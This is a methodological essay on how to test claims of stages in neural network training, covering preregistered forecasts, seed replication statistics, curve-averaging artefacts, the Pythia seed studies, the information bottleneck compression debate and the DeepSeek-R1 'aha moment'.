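Developers of large models sometimes register a forecast because they can afford only one run. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had registered a prediction of GPT-4's score on coding problems before the model finished training. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, describe a more open approach at Marin, an "open lab" that shares its code, data and training logs and posts all its experiments as public issues on GitHub.

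According to Marin's *About Delphi*, a preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, using 300 times less computing power than the run. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. The run ended with a lower loss, which is better for the model, but whether the forecast succeeded depends on its margin of error. *Message capacity and claim wording* did include a margin, predicting a transition in groups of communicating language models at 0.435 ± 0.03.

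These forecasts show that registration is practical for very large runs. But a network could reach the same final loss with or without stages, so a stage claim needs a predicted boundary and a window.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

In 2015 Kaplan and Irvin compared large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration is a plausible reason for the drop, but other things about medical trials changed over those decades.

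In 2021 Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of psychology papers from the same period whose plans had passed peer review before the results were known. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose advance review for riskier hypotheses. Even so, 96% is too high to be a believable success rate for honest predictions.

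Deviations are normal. Also in 2021, Claesen and colleagues compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans and found only two with no deviations. Nine of the studies disclosed none of their deviations. Readers should therefore compare a preregistered paper with its plan. Opus and Lu list their seven deviations, which is a reason to trust them more.

### Objections and replies

Preregistration restricts only the test, so researchers can still explore beforehand. They mostly discover stages by exploring, and a strict plan at that point could stop them from noticing anything new. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests running preliminary experiments to build intuition before registering. Howe found the 84% pattern by exploring, then tested it on new runs.

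A registered prediction can also be too vague to fail, such as "a transition early in training". Submitting the analysis as code that returns "pass" or "fail" helps prevent this. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) went further and used software that would not open the later test sets if anyone had altered the registered plan. Strict rules can still allow near misses to be reported. Under the rules in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a clear trend that misses its threshold is reported with both the failed test and the size of the trend.

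Preregistering a theory or a measure does not make it a good one. Howe registered rank correlation as the way to compare forecasts, and a simple rule based on the training loss scored just as well as the previous-token component (0.977 for both). But the loss rule typically gave only 50 steps of warning, compared with 975 for the previous-token component, so rank correlation did not capture the main difference between them. Howe reported the failure and changed the measure for later tests, and the change is visible because the original measure was registered.

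The objection about large runs is harder to answer, because nobody will train ten copies of a frontier model, but even one registered prediction is useful. If a boundary is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic axis spanning a factor of 1,000, a window of ±20% would contain it by chance only 6% of the time. The window can come from smaller runs or from a formula, such as the one for induction heads in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025). A single success would be evidence about that run, but not about how often the stage appears.

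Public checkpoints raise a different problem, because an analyst may have seen the curves, or read a paper about them, before registering. An honest analyst discloses this, as *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) does when it describes its third study as "not blind to the direction" of the pattern it tests. A measurement nobody has made on those checkpoints gives a fairer test, although different measures of one run often move together. Training new seeds is better still, because nobody can have seen their curves.

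## Repeating the run with other random seeds

Retraining the same network with new seeds shows whether a stage depends on the random choices in one run, but the answer also depends on what the analyst counts as the same stage.

### What counts as the same stage

Two replicates can agree on a stage in four respects:

- Existence: the detector finds the stage in both runs.
- Order: the stage comes before and after the same events.
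- Date: the boundaries lie within a tolerance fixed beforehand.
- Mechanism: the same kind of change inside the network produces it.

The length of a stage can vary widely between seeds even when a trend in that length holds. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), networks go through a plateau before they learn a task. With three seeds at one setting, the plateau lasted 10,867 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 3,349, so the step at which one run left the plateau would be a poor guide to when another would. But across seeds, the plateau got longer as the dataset grew.

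Different seeds will agree on the order of two events whenever one happens early in every run and the other happens late, so agreement on order can be too easy to achieve. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained networks of six sizes with three seeds each. The point at which a network learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but a collapse in the effective dimension of the network's representations came first in all 54 combinations of task, size and seed. Those 54 combinations also come from only 18 runs. For easy tasks, the order sometimes depended on the accuracy threshold.

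### What five or ten successes prove

If a stage appears in all n replicates, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is

$$p_{\text{low}}=0.025^{1/n}$$

| Successes | Lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% |
| 36 of 36 | 90% |

A stage that occurs in only 70% of runs has a 17% chance of appearing in all of the first five. Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to find the same first four stages in all five of their language-model runs, but those stages could therefore still be missing from many other runs. Hu and colleagues used 40 replicates per setting for their training maps, so anything that appears in all 40 has a much tighter lower bound on its frequency, 91%.

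The bound also depends on which runs the analyst counts. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained a language model with eight seeds. Five runs converged to a similar quality, and three ended clearly worse. The study excluded those three on quality alone, before computing its main measure, but still listed all eight. Suppose a stage appeared in exactly the five good runs. The estimated rate of that stage would be at least 48% among runs that converge, but between 24% and 91% among all runs started.

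Rerunning the same seed can't show how often a stage appears across seeds, because the reruns share their starting weights and data order. It does show how sensitive training is to rounding. In *Forking* (2026), reruns of one seed already differed slightly in loss at step 2 because the hardware did not round every sum identically, and such differences can lead to different trajectories.

### Two ways to get the shape wrong

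Researchers often average their replicates into one curve. Suppose each run's score jumps from 0 to 1 within 50 steps, and the jumps come at step 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 1,500 steps. The average score at any step is then the share of runs that have already jumped. If the timing of the jumps is normally distributed, the average takes about 3,800 steps (2.56 standard deviations) to climb from 0.1 to 0.9. The length of that climb measures how much the timing varies between seeds, not how fast any network learned.

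Psychologists have known since the 1950s that averaging learning curves can make sudden improvement look gradual. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each went from guessing to near-perfect accuracy between one block of six trials and the next, yet the averaged curve rose gradually. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, argue that averaging has made animal learning look slower than it is. They recommend lining up the curves at the point where each animal reaches a fixed criterion before averaging them.

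Alignment can create the opposite error, a false jump in the average. If ten runs rise along the same straight line, with 100 checkpoints each and independent noise of standard deviation σ, the largest rise between neighbouring checkpoints in each run will be about 3.5σ from noise alone. If an analyst aligns the runs at that rise and averages them, the noise elsewhere shrinks to about 0.3σ, but the false jump stays at about 3.5σ. Adding more runs makes the jump look clearer. With independent noise, the average dips below the line just before the jump, peaks above it just after, and otherwise stays close to the line, which is a warning sign that the jump is false. Smoothing or correlated noise can spread the dip and the peak until they look like two levels.

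Aligning at a criterion has the same weakness. Suppose a learner always has a 75% chance of being right, and the criterion is three consecutive blocks with at least five of six answers correct. The block just before those three must have had fewer than five correct answers, or the run of good blocks would have started earlier. The expected score is therefore 59% in that block and 89% in each of the next three, so the aligned curve jumps by 30 points although the learner never improved.

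Smith and Ell checked for this by simulating 676 combinations of true ability before and after the criterion. People in two real experiments had gone from about 55% to 96%, and in the simulation only a true change of about that size produced such scores, so the human jumps were real. A researcher who aligns training runs can run the same check with null curves. Aligning on one half of the test questions and plotting the score on the other half also helps, though this removes only the noise from the questions, not fluctuations in the network.

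The simplest protection is to plot every run separately. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) does this because each run is stable but different runs settle in different places, and an average with error bars would make them look erratic.

### Fifty language-model runs

*PolyPythias* provides runs with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each size, nine runs were new and the tenth was an existing run from the Pythia family of language models. Every run lasts 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints: the starting weights, ten at powers of two up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. The seed changes both the starting weights and how the text is shuffled, so one cannot separate their effects using these runs.

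The researchers fitted an HMM to statistics of the weights at each size. They fixed the number of states at five so that they could compare sizes, and they report that five was close to the best number by BIC for every size. A run that passes through five states in sequence must have four boundaries, so the timing of the boundaries is a finding but their number is not. The table gives each boundary's mean step and its spread across seeds, in thousands of steps.

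| Weights | First boundary | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M (two outliers excluded) | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

At the four smaller sizes, all 40 runs went through the states in a linear sequence, and the dates agree closely. At 410M, eight of the ten runs did, but the dates of the first three boundaries vary widely among those eight. The spread of the first boundary's date is larger than its mean. Since no date can be negative, at least one seed must have crossed that boundary far later than the others, and "step 18,000" may not be close to the date for any of them.

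The paper's text puts the first transition around step 1,000, the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the last around step 100,000. In the table, however, the second and third boundaries come after step 10,000 at every size. A later passage agrees with the table, putting them between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The table is the better source for anyone citing the dates of these stages.

A smooth drift would also produce close agreement between seeds. In the 14M runs, the four states after the first boundary last about 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. Dividing the time from step 5,000 to the end into four equal pieces would put the boundaries at 39,500, 74,000 and 108,500, within 2,000 steps of the reported ones. Equal pieces fit the other model sizes less well. At 70M, each state lasts longer than the one before, as it would if a smooth curve gradually flattened out.

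Standardising the statistics across seeds, as *PolyPythias* describes, would remove such a shared drift. It would also remove most of what could make ten runs change state at nearly the same step. Since the runs did change state at nearly the same step, the drift was probably still in the data.

The learning-rate schedule is another shared cause. In all the runs, the learning rate warms up from near zero to its peak by about step 2,000, and all ten 160M runs crossed their first boundary at the 2,000-step checkpoint. New seeds cannot show whether the network or the schedule determined this timing, because every seed had the same schedule.

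The researchers warn that the early transitions may be too consistent across seeds to be informative. They had hoped to link the states to the formation of particular mechanisms. If a run that changed state early also formed a mechanism early, that would suggest a connection, but this comparison isn't possible when all the runs change state together. They suggest intervening in training instead.

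### The two outlier seeds

Seeds 3 and 4 at 410M finished with poor accuracy. The researchers flagged a run as an outlier if its final score on any of four benchmarks was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten seeds. This rule can miss two bad runs because both inflate the standard deviation. If two of ten seeds did equally badly on a benchmark, neither could be more than two standard deviations from the mean, however low their scores were.

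In this case, other evidence supports the label. Both runs had sudden spikes in their training loss. Both also entered the HMM's third state (numbered 2) prematurely, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later fell back to an earlier state. They left the usual path long before their benchmark scores dropped, which suggests that an HMM could help detect a failing run early. But when the researchers tried to predict final accuracy from part of a run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

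The number of checkpoints that a 410M run spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final accuracy (R² = 0.99). Two failed runs supply much of that variation, which makes the result less impressive. With ten runs and four independent counts, even unrelated numbers would give an R² of about 0.44 on average. At 70M and 160M, where no run failed, R² was 0.41 and 0.03.

Excluding the two runs when dating the stages is reasonable, since the researchers disclose the exclusion and describe both runs. The two runs still belong in the count of how often the stages appear. The stages appeared in eight of ten runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for that rate.

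### Four phases in how far the seeds disagree

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to measure something that no single run can show. At each checkpoint, they compared the probabilities that models with different seeds gave to the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They found four phases:

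| Phase | Steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0–16 | All models give every token about the same probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16–256 | They come to match how often each word occurs |
| Sharp divergence | 256–2,000 | They start to use context, each in its own way |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Larger models gradually become more alike |

The third phase is the most surprising, because the models grow less alike while each keeps improving, and a loss curve would not show this divergence. The measured disagreement changes direction at 256 and 2,000, so these boundaries appear whether the time axis is linear or logarithmic. Their timing is only approximate, because the checkpoints are at powers of two.

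The evidence for the boundary at step 16 is much weaker. Fehlauer and colleagues note that the learning rate is still very small then, and list the warm-up as a possible source of artefacts. If the learning rate rises linearly over 1,430 steps, the first 16 steps together equal less than a tenth of one step at the full rate, and the first 256 equal about 23. The models may look unchanged at step 16 only because training has barely changed their weights.

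The last phase depends on model size, and the smallest models hardly reconverge, ending about as far apart as they began. Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same four phases on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A second family of models, MultiBERT, had no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, so Fehlauer and colleagues could look only for the last two phases there, and they found both.

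Each model size has only one curve, averaged over ten overlapping pairs of the five seeds, so nobody can calculate a success rate across seeds. *PolyPythias* divided the same training runs with an HMM, but its stages are almost entirely different. Three of the four phases end by step 2,000, before most of the HMM's first states end. Only 12 of the 154 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or earlier, so the HMM had little chance of finding the early phases.

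### Skills that some runs never learn

A third study of the Pythia seeds found much less regularity. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave the models a sequence followed by an incomplete copy of it and looked for the first checkpoint that predicted the missing token. All ten runs at 160M and at 410M eventually succeeded, but at widely varying steps, and some of the smaller models never succeeded.

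Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. This probability is continuous, so a scoring threshold did not create the jump. To test the mechanism, Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, from the checkpoint after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Inserting the patterns of up to 16 attention heads (the components that compute them) recovered most of the improvement.

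They used a single prompt because the date varied from one prompt to another, even within one run. When they did compare several copying prompts, at 410M, they kept only the seeds that had solved all of them, and their table lists seven. All ten seeds may therefore have a skill by one test, but only seven by a stricter one.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this kind of success and failure with far more seeds. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, separating runs that could handle the longer numbers from runs that could not. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. The share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually, apart from one abrupt change between two and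 three layers.

A researcher with one run per size could mistake a gradual rise in the success rate for a threshold. Suppose the success rates at five sizes are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The five runs have a 57% chance of showing only failures up to some size and only successes after it, even though the success rate rises in equal steps. Taking the median over many seeds would not help, because the median also switches from failure to success once the rate passes 50%.

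The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous error based on the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. They found the same pattern in a real language model with 500 million weights. They randomly reset its final attention layer and output layer 80 times, training the model further after each reset. When 5% of the new training data was multiple-choice questions, most runs scored near zero. At 10% the runs split into two clusters, and above 20% all 80 reached about the level of guessing or better. The loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster, so ordinary variation between seeds does not explain the split.

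Zhao and colleagues varied model size and the mix of data, and compared runs at the end of training. They regard the difference between a model that has the skill and one that lacks it as real, and their result does not show that jumps during a run are illusions. The distinction between a single run and a population of runs carries over to training stages. If every run that lacks a skill has the same small chance of acquiring it at each step, each run will show a genuine jump at a step that depends on its seed, while the share of runs with the skill will rise smoothly.

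### An event in two seeds out of four

In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues studied four seeds of the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages. They measured susceptibilities, which describe how the loss on a particular token varies with the overall loss under small changes to one attention head's weights. The model has 16 heads, so each token has 16 susceptibilities. They then used the UMAP algorithm to draw the tokens on a flat map, placing those with similar numbers close together.

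By the end of training, the maps for all four seeds had much the same layout, including a "spacing fin", a projection made of spaces that follow other spaces. The fin developed differently across seeds, however. In seeds 1 and 2, a group of spacing tokens broke away from the main body. In seed 1, the group had separated by step 9,000 and was rejoining by step 17,500. No such break appeared in seeds 3 and 4. A researcher who had run only the first two seeds would have seen the break in both and could have declared a separation stage. With the break in two of four seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that show it is 7% to 93%.

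The break may also have happened in the other two seeds without being seen. Wang and colleagues drew maps at only four checkpoints, chosen to suit the stages of seed 1, so they could have missed a short separation between checkpoints. They say they did not examine the other seeds as closely and do not know why the seeds differ.

Their results also show why "the same mechanism" needs a definition. All four networks developed induction heads, but in different places: heads 6 and 7 of the second layer in seed 1, head 0 in seed 2, head 6 in seed 3, and heads 1 and 3 in seed 4. The head numbering is arbitrary, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. But having one induction head rather than two is a real difference, and an analyst should decide beforehand whether it counts as a different mechanism.

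### New seeds and new settings

Even if every seed gives the same result, that result applies only to the data, architecture and learning-rate schedule that the runs shared. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), a language model's reward collapsed during reinforcement learning. At each of four learning rates, it collapsed at the same point for all three seeds. At two lower rates, it did not collapse for any of the three, although training continued past the point where the pattern at higher rates predicted a collapse. Whether the reward collapsed in these runs depended on the learning rate and not on the seed. It also depends on another training setting, which was the same in all the runs.

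The date of a stage can be just as sensitive to training settings. Howe's 30 calibration runs learned to copy repeated text between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the slowest took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Halving the batch size made the delay between the warning sign and copying 2.35 times as long, a much larger change than any new seed caused.

When a stage disappears in a new setting, the cause is clear only if one thing changed. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160M-parameter models with four new seeds on a different collection of text, and none learned the copying task that all ten original runs had learned. They suspect the new text was the cause. But the new runs also lasted only 5,000 steps, compared with 143,000 for the originals, so they may have ended too soon.

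*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) studies the effects of seeds and training data separately, following social bias across ten Pythia seeds and across 25 data mixtures. Each mixture has only one seed, so part of any difference between two mixtures could come from the seed. The two sets of models also differ in size, at 410 million and 1 billion weights, which makes it hard to say whether seeds or data matter more.

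A researcher with enough compute for ten runs has to choose which claim to test. If the runs differ only in their seeds and the stage appears in all ten, the lower bound on how often it appears under those settings is 69%. If the researcher also draws a new learning rate, batch size and sample of text for each run, from ranges fixed in advance, ten successes give the same bound for the whole range of settings. But if the stage failed to appear in one of these runs, the researcher couldn't tell which change was responsible.

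When researchers suspect that a particular training setting affects the stage boundaries, it works better to run five seeds at each of two values of that setting. For the Pythia models, the obvious setting to test is the learning-rate warm-up. Researchers could train five seeds with the usual warm-up and five with one twice as long, saving extra checkpoints around steps 256 and 2,000. This would show whether the boundaries that Fehlauer and colleagues found stay where they are or move with the schedule.

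## A disputed stage: the compression phase in information bottleneck theory

In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a network trains in two phases: a short fitting phase, when it learns to predict the labels, and a long compression phase, when it discards information about its inputs. This matched their information bottleneck theory, in which an ideal layer keeps only the information that helps to predict the label. They credited compression with the network's success on new examples. Other researchers then measured a slightly different network and found no compression, which started an argument about how to measure information in a network.

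### Measuring information in a layer

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an input X and a layer's activity T (the outputs of all its neurons), it is

$$I(X;T)=H(T)-H(T\mid X),\qquad H(T)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

H(T) is the entropy of the activity, or its uncertainty in bits, and H(T|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. An ordinary network always responds to the same input in the same way, so H(T|X) is zero and the information equals H(T). If a layer responds differently to each of 4,096 equally likely inputs, it carries log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, but if it only sorts them into two equal groups, it carries 1 bit.

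Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. Its neurons used the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They cut that range into 30 equal bins, noted which bin each neuron's output fell into, and calculated the entropy of the resulting combinations. Information about both the input and the label rose at first. Information about the input then slowly fell, which they called compression.

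### How bins can produce the fall

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Dapello, Kolchinsky and colleagues (2018) reproduced this result with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more widely used function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they divided the range between the smallest and largest outputs of the whole run into 100 equal bins. Information about the input rose in every ReLU layer and never fell.

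They explained the difference with a single neuron that multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies tanh. Their formula gives these values for 30 equal bins:

| Weight | Share of inputs in the two outermost bins | Measured information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 bits |

As the weight grows, tanh pushes nearly every output close to −1 or 1, so two bins hold almost all of them. The neuron has lost no information, because different inputs still give different outputs at any weight. It also hasn't learned anything, so the table works as a null curve. Increasing a weight is enough to make the estimate rise and then fall. With ReLU and bins of fixed width, half the inputs land in the bin at zero and the rest spread out, so once the weight is large, each doubling adds about half a bit.

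The same reasoning applies to a whole tanh network. With unlimited precision, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activity, so the true information on a finite dataset stays at its maximum, the logarithm of the dataset's size. Here that is 12 bits in every hidden layer throughout training. For a continuous range of inputs, it is infinite. Any fall in the measured curve comes from grouping distinct activities into the same bin. When Saxe and colleagues binned at the computer's full precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits. Only the smallest, highest layers compressed, near the very end of training, when tanh outputs came so close to ±1 that the computer rounded them to the same value.

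The position of the bins matters too. The tanh function turns 3 into 0.995 and 8 into 0.9999998, and 30 equal bins put both in the top bin. Saxe and colleagues instead spaced the bins evenly over the neuron's input to tanh, which places many more of them near outputs of −1 and 1. The kind of network and the training were the same as before, but compression disappeared from most layers. The network itself has no bins, so neither spacing is the correct one.

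### The argument during review

According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), when Saxe and colleagues submitted their paper to a conference with public reviews, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and they presented a ReLU network that did go through both phases.

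Saxe and colleagues responded with two estimators that do not use bins. One adds random noise to the activities, only for the calculation, and the other uses the distances between neighbouring activities. Neither showed compression with ReLU. Noshad and colleagues later tried a new estimator on a ReLU network and saw both phases.

The original comparison had changed both the activation function and the number of bins. Lorenzen and colleagues separated them by measuring both networks with 30, 100 and 256 bins. The table combines some of their results with those of Saxe and colleagues, all for the small network and its 4,096 patterns.

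| Estimator | tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 30 equal bins | Compression in every layer | Estimate breaks down |
| 100 equal bins | Compression in the layers that can be told apart | No compression |
| Bins evenly spaced before tanh | None in most layers | Not applicable |
| Added noise | Compression | No compression |
| Neighbour distances | Compression in several layers | No compression |

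The estimate makes later layers appear to contain more information about the label than the earlier layers that feed them, which is impossible.

So the activation function, not the number of bins, explains why the two groups disagreed about tanh and ReLU, as long as the estimator has a fixed scale. But the agreement between estimators supports this less than it seems to, because they share a sensitivity to distance. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, points out that the size of the added noise plays much the same role as the width of a bin. In both cases, the measured information falls when activities shrink towards one point or gather into tight clusters. This shrinking or clustering, which Geiger calls geometric compression, is a real change in the network but not a loss of information.

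Geiger also reviewed 21 papers that had looked for compression during training:

| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| Found compression | 6 |
| Did not find it | 6 |
| Mixed | 9 |

Geiger argues that results from different estimators are not comparable even when the plots' axes have the same labels, so a majority in these numbers can't settle the dispute. Some of the disagreement also comes from training itself. Chelombiev and colleagues, whose paper is one of the mixed cases, found that, depending on the starting weights, information about the input could rise and then fall, fall and then rise, only rise, or stay the same. Some of their ReLU networks compressed, although the average showed no compression. ReLU networks trained with weight decay did compress.

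### An exact measurement

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the need for an estimate by training quantized networks, in which each neuron's output can take only 256 values (8 bits). Every layer rounds its outputs before passing them on, both during and after training. Binning, by contrast, rounds a copy of the outputs for analysis, while the next layer receives the originals. Because a quantized network itself uses the rounded values, researchers can calculate the information exactly by counting how often each combination of values occurs.

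They used the same 4,096 patterns and the same layer sizes, and trained 50 networks with tanh and 50 with ReLU for 8,000 epochs each.

| Layer | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Fitting, then compression | Fitting, then compression |
| Last hidden layer | Fitting with a brief dip, then compression | Fitting, no compression |
| Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant, near the maximum | Fitting, little or no compression |

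Lorenzen and colleagues report fitting in all layers. It must have been slight in the earlier tanh layers, because the information hardly changed. They conclude that no hidden ReLU layer compressed on this task.

That conclusion does not extend to every ReLU network. On a second task, they trained networks with successive ReLU layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons to recognise handwritten digits. Small compression phases appeared in these layers after about 1,500 epochs.

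Compression therefore occurs in some networks but is not a general stage of training. Binning exaggerated the original finding but did not wholly produce it. With 30 bins, every layer of the tanh network seemed to compress, but the exact measurement confirms this only for the output and the last hidden layer.

Lorenzen and colleagues anticipate the objection that they only moved the rounding from the analysis into the network. They answer that the measurement now describes information the network really has or lacks. This is a good answer, but it limits the result to networks with that precision. When they allowed only 4 bits per neuron, more layers became distinguishable and the plots looked like the original ones, but the networks were less accurate. This suggests that coarse bins discard information the network needs. At 32 bits, the usual precision, almost no information was lost between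 layers. Compression in an 8-bit network is therefore weak evidence of compression in its 32-bit counterpart.

Exact measurement also reveals little about larger networks. The digit networks with a two-neuron layer reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks without such a narrow layer reached about 95% or more, but the information in their hidden layers stayed near its maximum throughout training, even with 8-bit rounding. Exact measurement is the best way to avoid relying on an arbitrary estimator when the network is small enough, but in larger networks it may show no change during training.

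### Whether compression helps

The claim that compression makes networks generalise is a separate matter, and it has fared worse. Saxe and colleagues found an example of every combination:

| | Performs well on new examples | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses | tanh network with the usual training set | tanh network with 30% of the data |
| Does not compress | ReLU network; a linear network | Another linear network |

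For the linear networks, they assumed a fixed amount of noise and could then calculate the information exactly, so the result did not depend on a choice of bins.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed compression to the randomness of training on small batches of examples. Saxe and colleagues also tested this explanation by training on all the examples at every step, which removes that randomness, and found that tanh networks compressed just as robustly.

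A network sometimes has to ignore part of its input. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 useful inputs and 70 that contained only noise. The network's information about the noise rose briefly and then fell, while its information about the useful inputs increased. Its total information about the input showed no compression, even though it was discarding noise. The discarding happened during fitting, so even here there was no separate second stage.

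Geiger judges the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. Networks with wide or convolutional layers often keep nearly all the information about their inputs and still achieve state-of-the-art results, so compression can't be necessary for good performance. Some studies did find that compression in the output layer goes with better generalisation. Geiger attributes this to more confident networks producing fewer distinct output patterns, which would make compression a by-product of learning the task.

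### New phases from other measures

Some researchers have studied the same question with a different measure. In *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, Schneider and Prabhushankar (2024) measured how well the input could be reconstructed from a layer's activity. In common image classifiers such as ResNet and VGG, they found three phases in which the reconstruction error stays nearly constant, then falls, then rises. They also proved that such phases exist for single-layer networks under a simplified model of the data. The final rise resembles compression because the input becomes harder to reconstruct from the layer's activity.

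Reconstruction error is finite and needs no bins, but measuring it requires a decoder, a model that reconstructs the input from a layer's activity. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) compares trained image classifiers with random ones, rather than following a network through training. In layers that reduce their input to fewer dimensions, larger decoders kept recovering more of it, so any one decoder gives only a lower bound on what can be recovered. The comparison between trained and random layers depended less on decoder size. In 18 of 20 cases, the smallest and largest decoders gave the same answer on whether the trained layer kept more than the random one. For a claim about phases, the equivalent check is whether the error starts to rise at the same training step with a small decoder and a large one.

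*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo2 7B, a public large language model with 7 billion weights, went through the original two phases, first gaining information about the text it had to predict and then compressing information about its input. Smaller models had difficulty compressing late in training.

Their estimator uses soft bins. It rescales each activity to length 1, compares its direction with a set of random directions, and divides it among them according to how close they are. The rescaling improves on fixed bins because growing or shrinking activities can no longer change the result by themselves. Clustering can still change it. Bin width is replaced by a temperature setting, which controls how sharply the estimator divides each activity.

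The meaning of "input" has also changed. Most long passages occur only once, so for most of their results Conklin and colleagues count only the current token as the input. One token appears in many contexts, so H(T|X) is no longer zero and the measure stays below its ceiling. But the measured information can then fall without the network discarding anything. Suppose that, on their scale from 0 to 1, the total entropy stays at 0.8 while the entropy for a given token rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because the model's representation now depends more on the surrounding words. The measured information drops from 0.3 to 0.2, which looks like compression although the model is using more of its input. Plotting the two entropies separately over the run would show which one changed, and repeating the plot at several temperatures would show whether the second phase depends on the width of the soft bins.

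## Claims of a sudden change in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

The most famous claim of a sudden change in a reasoning model depends largely on how often the model wrote the word "wait". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Training began from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had only learned to predict text. At each step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program rewarded answers that were correct and in the required format. Researchers call this recipe zero-RL because no fine-tuning on worked examples comes first. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

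DeepSeek used the phrase "aha moment" for two things. The first is a moment within a single answer, when a partly trained version of the model interrupted its algebra, wrote "wait" three times and started again. The second is a moment in training when the word "wait" suddenly became more common, and only this use of the phrase is a claim about stages.

### The curves behind the aha moment

DeepSeek's evidence for a change during training consists of two curves from one run. The first shows the combined count of ten reflective words chosen by three experts, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check". This count rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting value. The second curve shows only "wait", which was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek therefore reported that reflection in general grew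 gradually, and claimed a sudden change only for "wait".

Kou and colleagues, whose registered study of "wait" was discussed earlier, point out that these are raw counts. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, and if a model uses a word at a constant rate, answers five times as long will contain it five times as many times.

Around the time of the spikes, at step 8,200, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. It reports that both length and performance jumped as a result, but does not connect the change with "wait". If the spikes were unrelated to the new limit and could have started anywhere in the run, the chance of their starting within 200 steps of the change would be only about 4%. But if they began before step 8,200, the new limit cannot have started them. A plot of "wait" per 1,000 tokens around that step would help show whether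 it did.

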